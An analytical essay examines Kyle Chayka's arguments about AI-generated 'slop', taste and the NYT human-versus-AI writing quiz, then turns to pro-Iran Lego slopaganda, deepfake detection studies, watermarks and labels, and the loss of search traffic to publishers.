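Chayka also worries about people who only watch or read. In March 2026 he wrote about Silicon Valley's fondness for the word "taste". He kept hearing the argument that machines will soon do everything except decide what to do, so personal taste will be all that matters. Longreads reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called taste "a new core skill". *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era*, It's Her Factory's response to Chayka's column, quotes Sari Azout of Sublime, an upmarket service similar to Pinterest. Azout says AI can make anything but has "no idea what's actually worth making", which leaves that judgment to the user's taste.

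Chayka calls this "taste-washing", which he defines as "an attempt to give anti-humanist technologies a veneer of liberal humanism". He argues that AI companies need the association because many people outside Silicon Valley see the tools as a threat to their livelihoods and their sense of self. He may be right about the motive, but a claim that serves the companies can still be true. If anyone can produce a competent poster in seconds, choosing the poster becomes a bigger part of the job. Chayka himself thinks taste matters more than ever, but he doubts that people exercise it by using these products.

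In a later column, Chayka applied the trend forecaster Emily Segal's word "tasteslop" to the instant slickness of AI images, such as a living room with fancier furniture or a company logo in mid-century-modern style. Segal's *TASTESLOP* defines the word more broadly as "slop made out of things considered to be tasteful". Her example is a generated mood board for a brand, with Rimowa luggage, a thin-necked kettle and a book on the designer Dieter Rams. Each object was once a sign that somebody had chosen well, but when software puts them together, they show only that it has learned which objects get praised.

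Segal thinks good taste requires telling things apart and saying why one is better, knowing enough of the past to recognize echoes of it, and having personal reasons. A menswear writer she mentions likes Polo because the best dancers at a party he loved in his youth wore it. A model can learn that people admire Polo, but it doesn't have his personal reason for liking it. Segal doesn't limit tasteslop to AI, and her other examples include *Monocle* magazine and Muzak. She also wonders whether an agent that combed through reviews and found good, little-known restaurants would have good taste, and whether her own long-running Spotify station already does, which are awkward questions for Chayka too.

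### The New York Times quiz

Chayka's main evidence that people's taste is suffering is a March 9, 2026 quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of The New York Times, in which readers chose between short passages by people and by AI. Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* describes five pairs, with Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin and Carl Sagan among the human writers. Chayka wrote that nearly half of the participants preferred the AI texts. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, a company blog post, puts the figure at 54% of more than 86,000 people.

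The quiz results could mean that AI now writes very well. Chayka suggests that the online world may instead have become so "fragmented, deceptive, overstimulating, ersatz" that it has warped people's ability to exercise taste at all. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the quiz had no comparison group of people whose taste the internet hasn't affected, and there are no results for the same test from an earlier time, such as 1995.

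It was also a poor test of writing. With 86,000 participants, chance would hardly affect the result, but they all judged the same five pairs, and a different five might have reversed it. mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, points out that Claude, an AI, chose the human samples and not all of them were especially good. FlowingData (2026) adds that isolated short passages don't require sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favor human writers for now.

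Max Read offers a third explanation in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*. He notes that when passages are labeled, people consistently prefer the one labeled human, even if the label is false. They want to like human writing but are bad at recognizing it. In a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, participants identified the source of poems correctly only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. They seem to have mistaken the plain AI poems for human work and the difficult human poems for incoherent machine output. So people who took the Times quiz may have preferred a passage because they wrongly guessed that a human wrote it.

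Read also points out that companies train chatbots on comparisons of this kind. Human raters choose the better of two answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they usually prefer. A quiz with paired passages therefore tests AI on a task close to the one it was trained for.

A commenter on his article mentions an experiment from the 1920s, long before social media feeds existed. The critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without the poets' names, and they tended to prefer mediocre poems and dismiss difficult ones as incoherent. Chayka could still be right, since feeds may have made the problem worse, but a weakness for smooth writing is not evidence of a polluted internet.

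Testing Chayka's explanation against the simpler one would require changing people's exposure to feeds and seeing whether their preferences change too. Researchers could recruit heavy users, pay a random half to stay off algorithmic feeds for several months, and then show everyone the same unlabeled pairs, including some whole stories. If feeds warp taste, the people who stayed away should choose the AI passages less often, whereas if the AI prose is simply good, both groups should choose it equally often. By the usual statistical standards, the study would need about 2,400 people in each group to detect a gap of 54% against 50% if each person judged one pair, and fewer if each judged many.

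The researchers could improve the experiment by telling some participants that people wrote both passages, then explaining the deception afterward. If the preference for AI disappeared, Read would probably be right about the guessing. They could also include pairs that people actually did write, one acclaimed and one hackwork. Chayka's claim is about taste in general, so time away from feeds should change those choices too. If it didn't, he could still reply that a few months may not undo ten years of scrolling.

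The word "warped" raises a problem that no experiment can solve. Chayka describes taste as the pieces of culture that "we individually like and identify with". By that definition, a person who likes the AI passage is exercising taste, so Chayka needs a standard besides liking to call the choice a mistake. Segal's requirement that people be able to say why one thing is better would give him one.

### Lo-fi art and local newsletters

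Chayka generally advises people to think actively about their own taste and keep it separate from "the influence of digital machinery". The advice is vague, though he says his next book is about rebuilding human experience. His columns give more practical examples.

One response is a "lo-fi rebellion" in art and design. Now that gloss is easy to generate, Chayka writes, artists whose livelihoods AI threatens are moving toward "the scrawled, the sloppy, the seemingly mistake-riddled". Viewers can take the roughness as a sign that a person made the work, but only until image generators learn to imitate it, and there is no obvious reason why they can't. Read expects something similar in prose. He thinks readers will come to value whatever style they associate with people, perhaps run-on sentences, and move on to another as the models catch up. In a footnote, he gives the best reason to doubt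 that the models will catch up, which is that customers want smooth paragraphs for cover letters, so companies may not bother to make models write awkwardly.

Neighborhood newsletters look more durable. Chayka lists the Eastside Rag in Los Angeles, Wooden City in London and several in Brooklyn, and reports that many of their owners were surprised by how readily people paid. Beehiiv, a newsletter platform, told him that readers click on links in neighborhood newsletters two and a half times as often as in its average newsletter. Beehiiv profits from newsletters, and a small list of keen neighbors would click more than a large one, so the figure is evidence of enthusiasm rather than a large readership. Still, these newsletters don't depend on readers detecting AI by its style. Readers may know the writer, and can check in person whether a bakery has closed. The newsletters also fit advice Chayka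 gave well before the flood. In 2023 he told CJR that people wanted "smaller, more private spaces online" and more direct connections to creators.

### Grub Street and cartoons

The artist Mat Dryhurst thinks complaints about slop are misdirected. In *Why 'AI Slop' Is an Easy Scapegoat*, Dryhurst (2026) argues that people would be better off if half the energy they spend moaning about slop went into imagining other ways to appreciate art. The charge of scapegoating only partly fits Chayka, since he also blames feeds and investors, and a paid newsletter about eight blocks of Brooklyn is a different way of supporting culture. But he does blame AI tools when he calls them "anti-humanist technologies".

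Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, expects slop to become respectable. In *Slop Style*, Kelly (2026) compares it to animation, which began as a cheap substitute for live action and became a form people enjoy because it doesn't look real. He is already impressed by AI music videos about scientific papers. Making one without AI would take knowledge of the science as well as skill in composing, lyrics, choreography and filming, and the few people who might manage it would never bother. He predicts slop will keep its recognizable "accent" and sometimes be great.

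Kelly defines slop as "anything inferior produced by AI", so a great AI-made work would no longer count as slop. He means that AI-made work will become good, and that people may still call it slop affectionately. That is quite likely, but he is talking about the best examples, whereas Chayka complains about the ordinary ones that people scroll past all day.

Kelly's view has some historical support. Kommers and colleagues note that critics have often dismissed "low" culture and later come to appreciate it. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* gives examples. The penny chapbooks and ballads that came with printing included some drivel, but they also inspired writers from Shakespeare to Coleridge. In the 1700s, London's Grub Street produced hack pamphlets and employed Samuel Johnson, Daniel Defoe and Eliza Haywood. By 1908 about 8,000 five-cent cinemas were running nonstop, and later the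 B-movie studios trained Martin Scorsese and Francis Ford Coppola.

Those names are the successes, and most hacks left nothing that anyone reads. Grub Street also needed writers and B-movies needed directors, so producing rubbish paid people while they learned a craft. That may not be true of AI. Someone who generates a hundred fruit dramas may learn a good deal about plots, but probably less about drawing or acting. Scientific American concedes another difference, which is that slop is cheap to make but still takes up audiences' attention and makes them doubt what they are seeing.

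The historical argument is a fair response to Chayka's point about taste, where a few good works can make up for many bad ones, but it doesn't address his point about posting. People looked at a photo of a friend's sandwich because it was their friend's, and better AI films wouldn't give anyone a reason to start posting such photos again.

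## What the flood does to trust in images and news

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Chayka first saw the war through influencers in Dubai who were filming missiles over fancy hotels. On the KQED radio program *Social Media and AI Disrupt, Distort Iran War Coverage* (2026), he called such footage "both professionalized and totally informal". Everyone there had a good camera, but no news organization vouched for what they filmed.

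### The "information bomb"

In his column "War in the Age of the Online 'Information Bomb'", Chayka argues that personal footage now appears in the same stream as official military releases, AI-generated clips and memes. "Any clear hierarchy of trustworthy information remains elusive," he writes, and government agencies are as likely as anonymous trolls to post memes.

Chayka's argument about trust follows from his account of feeds. People who watched the evening news knew roughly who was reporting it, but in a feed ranked by attention, a news agency's video looks much like a stranger's. The SGNL (2026) describes impostors on X who exploit this by copying the format of open-source investigators, who check war footage against maps and satellite pictures.

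The White House has also made it harder to judge which sources to trust. On the KQED program, Drew Harwell of The Washington Post described official videos that mix real footage of missile strikes with clips from Call of Duty, SpongeBob SquarePants and Top Gun. A viewer who once treated a government release as a factual record now has to work out which parts of it are real.

Chayka's claim describes social media feeds better than it describes the world outside them. The SGNL reports that researchers traced one picture of a US base in Bahrain to a doctored Google Earth image from February 2025 by noticing the same cars in the same parking spots a year apart. Some people can still establish what happened, and some sources still deserve more trust than others. But someone who scrolled past the picture probably never saw the correction.

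### Explosive News

In March 2026, Lego-style animations mocking President Trump spread across social media. New Lines Magazine's *Slopaganda Comes of Age* (2026) describes one in which a plastic Trump plays dice in a casino and sinks into a pile of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, over a rap that taunts him for losing the war. Chayka was the first to report that a group called Explosive News, also known as Explosive Media, made the animations.

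Chayka thought Americans used to right-wing trolling might expect "a certain clickbait nihilism" from the videos' makers, but the group's representative was earnest. He told Chayka that every frame and hidden detail felt "like our own children", quoted a Persian proverb about words from the heart, and said he hoped viewers would glimpse something "more poetic, more human, maybe a bit more gentle". Chayka finds this an odd description of videos in which Trump's plastic butt is often on fire.

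The representative may have meant all of it, but that doesn't show that the outlet is independent. A spokesman who called himself Mr Explosive first denied to the BBC that he worked for the Iranian government, then admitted that the government was a "customer". He said his team had fewer than ten people. RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, a Canadian government analysis, links the outlet to Saeed Jalili, who represents the supreme leader on Iran's national security council. A man who strongly resembles one of the outlet's regular hosts worked on Jalili's social media during his 2024 presidential campaign.

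Chayka concludes that the worldwide spread of generative AI has caused "a kind of leveling", since aspiring creators anywhere can now work in the same visual styles. The outlet's history partly supports this. From June 2025 it made Farsi videos with human hosts, and few people watched. On March 7, 2026, it switched to English and to AI-generated Lego figures, and RRM Canada estimates that the videos reached at least 83 million people that month. The analysis uses the same number for views, so the count of people is doubtful. Accounts located in Russia or Iran supplied only about 4 million of those views. The new style presumably helped, but the switch to English and the timing, a week into a war with the United States, may also have contributed.

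The propaganda scholar Emma Briant told the BBC that tools trained largely on Western data give authoritarian governments the "culturally appropriate" material they used to lack. *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) cites analysts who credit decades of Iranian state messaging against the US and Israel. A video model can generate a convincing Lego figure, but the people making the videos still had to know enough about US politics to joke about Pete Hegseth's confirmation hearing.

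"Anywhere" also needs qualifying, because Iran's government had cut most people there off from the internet. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told McNeil that anyone in Iran with the bandwidth to generate and upload such videos is "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime".

### Slopaganda and the president

Researchers call this kind of material slopaganda, meaning AI-generated content used as political propaganda. KQED's *Iran Is Winning the Slopaganda War* lists the academic paper *Slopaganda*, by Michał Klincewicz, Mark Alfano and Amir Ebrahimi Fard. Fines Schlumberger's *Slopagande* (2026) connects the term with the rule that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. The programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed this rule in 2013, after watching an interviewer fail to keep up with Silvio Berlusconi's false statements. With AI,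 producing nonsense takes even less effort, but people must still check it by comparing details such as parked cars.

Trump has posted dozens of AI images and videos. Stuart A. Thompson of The New York Times, interviewed in WNYC's *Trump's A.I. Video "Propaganda"*, dates the habit to the 2024 campaign. After a backlash to Trump's claim that Haitians in Ohio were eating cats and dogs, he posted pictures of himself rescuing cats and dogs. In October 2025 he posted a video in which he wears a crown and drops excrement on protesters from a fighter jet. Supporters often make these clips and Trump reposts them. The podcaster Brenden Dilley, who leads one such group of supporters, has said the truth doesn't matter as long as a post goes viral.

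Nobody thinks the fighter-jet video is a recording, but other posts are harder to classify. When Trump shared an AI-generated video of Barack Obama's arrest, many commenters on his own platform asked whether it was real. Cuda (2026) reported in *Hot Type* in September that Trump had posted fake "footage" of bombs hitting the oil tanks on Iran's Kharg Island. That post supports Chayka's claim about a missing hierarchy better than any Lego cartoon does, because people would once have checked a stranger's video against a source like a president at war.

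The Bulwark's *The Slop Doctrine* explains that image generators appeal to propagandists because the most useful lies describe things that never happened, and the generators can supply pictures that nobody could have taken. Its examples include AI pictures of migrants swarming French shores, used by far-right parties in Europe, and depictions of Muslim men as dangerous outsiders by Hindu nationalists in Assam.

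AI-generated content can damage trust in at least three ways: people may believe a fake, doubt a real recording, or stop caring whether what they see is real.

### Believing a fake

In *Sure Enough to Share* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each participant watched 18 short, silent clips of everyday scenes and classified each one as real or AI-generated. Half were real, and half were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The weakest quarter scored 45% and the strongest 82%. On average, participants ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to other people. Those whose confidence exceeded their accuracy were also more willing to share clips, especially ones they thought were real.

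A smaller experiment suggests that the best fakes are harder to detect. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 clips to 87 people with no professional background in AI or video. Overall accuracy was 60%, but it was only 43% for clips that Veo 3 made from a written description. Viewers judged the other 57% of those clips to be real, compared with 64% of the real clips. The generated clips were the best of several attempts, which a careful propagandist would also select.

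Participants in both experiments were told to look for AI, which few people do while scrolling, so people could be more likely to believe fakes in their ordinary feeds. On the other hand, the clips came without sound, captions or a named account, which often reveal a fake.

### Doubting a real recording

In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, people mistook 37% of the real clips for AI. Kapwing estimates that roughly a fifth of the clips shown to new YouTube Shorts accounts are AI-generated. If people judged equally well in such a feed, then out of every 100 clips they would correctly call 12 AI and wrongly call 29 AI, so about 70% of their accusations would be false. They would probably accuse less often if they knew that most clips were real, but unless they got better at telling the difference, they would also miss more fakes.

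(Sarfraz and colleagues report a general bias toward suspecting AI. Their averages don't show one, since they imply that viewers called slightly under half of the clips AI when exactly half were. The suspicion was real for nature footage, where people rejected 52% of the genuine clips.)

The best-known case from the Iran war involved a video of Benjamin Netanyahu at an Israeli press conference. Tiffany Hsu of The New York Times told KQED that people watching a clip of it thought they saw six fingers on his hand, and concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he was dead. Netanyahu then filmed himself ordering coffee near Jerusalem with his hands conspicuously raised, and the café posted photos. Many people decided that the coffee video was also fake, and some generated clips of Elvis in the same café to show how easily such a video could be made.

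A survey from Sudan gives some idea of how common such doubt can become. Supporters of the army spread a rumor that Hmedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, had died, and that later videos showed a twin, a robot or an AI fake. The survey, conducted by Beam Reports and cited in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), included 378 people who had since seen him on video. Only 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. The survey can't separate suspicion of AI from hope that he was dead, and a third of a larger group of respondents said the news of his death had made them happy.

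*Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) divided 100 people into a group that watched AI-generated videos and a control group that watched human-made ones, then showed both groups human-made videos. Realistic AI videos undermined people's confidence in the authentic ones that followed. The sample is small, and the study doesn't establish how long the doubt would last outside the experiment.

Doubt of this kind helps anyone caught on camera, who can now call the recording a deepfake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) say earlier evidence for it is inconclusive when the recording is a video, so the Netanyahu story does not show that the tactic usually works.

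### No longer caring which is which

If Chayka's Lego story shows any of the three harms, it is mostly the harm to trust. The videos are obviously animated. New Lines Magazine argues that people who shared the pro-Iran videos were "choosing to believe" them. They hoped Iran was winning, without necessarily thinking it was, and the videos expressed that hope.

That sounds right for many viewers, but someone can enjoy a cartoon and still care about the truth. People laughed at drawings of politicians long before AI, and 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* (2026) points out that even Lego propaganda isn't new, though it argues that the speed and scale are.

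The cartoons also make false claims. One shows Iranian forces capturing an American pilot who was actually rescued by US special forces. The BBC found an American TikTok influencer who told her followers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate" and had revealed that the rescue was a secret mission for uranium. She knew the videos were animated and evidently cared whether their story was true, but she believed a false one. An animated video can therefore mislead people without being mistaken for real footage, and tests of whether people can spot AI would not measure this.

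The closest experimental evidence on indifference comes from a study of political reputations. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that fabricated videos made participants think worse of politicians even when they realized the videos were fake. Fact-checks made participants less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politicians' standing. The ill feeling had largely faded by the end of the week. The study supports indifference only indirectly, because people can be affected by a video they know is false and still care that it is false. A better test would tell people that the pilot scene never happened and count how many share it anyway.

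The evidence is uneven. Experiments show that people often mistake good AI video for real footage and often distrust real footage too. Chayka's column describes conditions in which both mistakes are likely. His reporting on Explosive News instead documents how a small team with a government customer reached a huge foreign audience using pictures that were not presented as real.

### Labels and watermarks

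The obvious remedy is to mark AI material. A visible label identifies it to viewers directly. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a hidden pattern that software can detect. A provenance record, usually in a format called C2PA, is a signed note attached to a file that describes how it was made. These methods can work. The parked cars suggested that the picture of the Bahrain base was doctored, and the news agency AFP confirmed this by finding a SynthID mark in it.

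A watermark is good evidence that an image is AI-generated, but its absence proves very little, because plenty of tools don't add one and people can remove it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which an attacker generates an image, strips out its watermark and provenance record, and then uses a stolen certificate to sign a screen capture of it as a genuine photograph. A well-kept list of trusted signers protects against this only if somebody has noticed and reported the theft.

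Labels that stay in place may not change much either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages were equally persuasive whether the label named AI or a human expert as the writer, although most participants believed the labels. This isn't necessarily a failure, since a good argument for paying athletes is still good if a machine wrote it. The Debrief describes a more worrying experiment, in which more than 400 people judged science posts. An AI label could make misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible.

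Labels are useful for realistic images of events, where viewers may be wrong about whether a camera was there. The absence of a label can't prove that a recording of Netanyahu is real, and a label on a Lego video would only repeat what viewers already know. Provenance records from cameras are more promising against false doubt because they offer positive evidence that a recording is real, if people trust the signature more than they trusted the café footage.

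### Are the fears overstated?

Some evidence suggests that AI adds less to misinformation than people expect. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false claims about either the missing airliner MH370 or Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as text, with AI-generated still images, or with real videos taken out of context. The visual versions were not uniformly more persuasive than text, though real video with a misleading context was more credible and engaging on Ukraine. Someone who wants to mislead people about a war may therefore do better with real video taken out of context than with AI-generated images.

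The Lego videos drew enormous numbers of views, but McNeil notes that their influence is unclear. Pursuit's *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran* argues that slopaganda gives people "a new ally in their fight" rather than trying to convince them of anything new. If so, studies of its effect should look for firmer opinions among people who already agreed, not changed minds or votes.

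These are good reasons to doubt that a single fake will sway a country, but they do little to weaken Chayka's argument, which is about the stream as a whole. The study by Hameleers and van der Meer compared single messages and used AI stills, not AI video, so it could not detect the slow loss of confidence in everything that the café episode and the Sudanese survey suggest. No one has shown that loss on a large scale, either.

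### AI search and the people who check

In May 2024, when Google was adding AI-written answers to its search results, Chayka also objected that AI search gives nobody a reason to produce new, correct information. A publisher pays a reporter to find something out, the software summarizes the article, and the reader never visits the page that would have earned the money back.

Publishers have since lost search traffic, as he feared. Google search sent about a third less traffic to news sites worldwide in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to Chartbeat figures that the Reuters Institute published in January 2026. AI answers are probably not the only cause. But the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of Google searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. Searches that trigger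 a summary may differ from other searches, so the summary may not explain the whole gap.

Subscribers still pay for some reporting, as the neighborhood newsletters show, so "nobody" is too strong. The loss is also uneven. AFP and the other organizations that check pictures need someone to pay for the work, and for many publishers that money depends on readers visiting their sites. Explosive Media, which has a government as a customer, doesn't need anyone to click through from Google.
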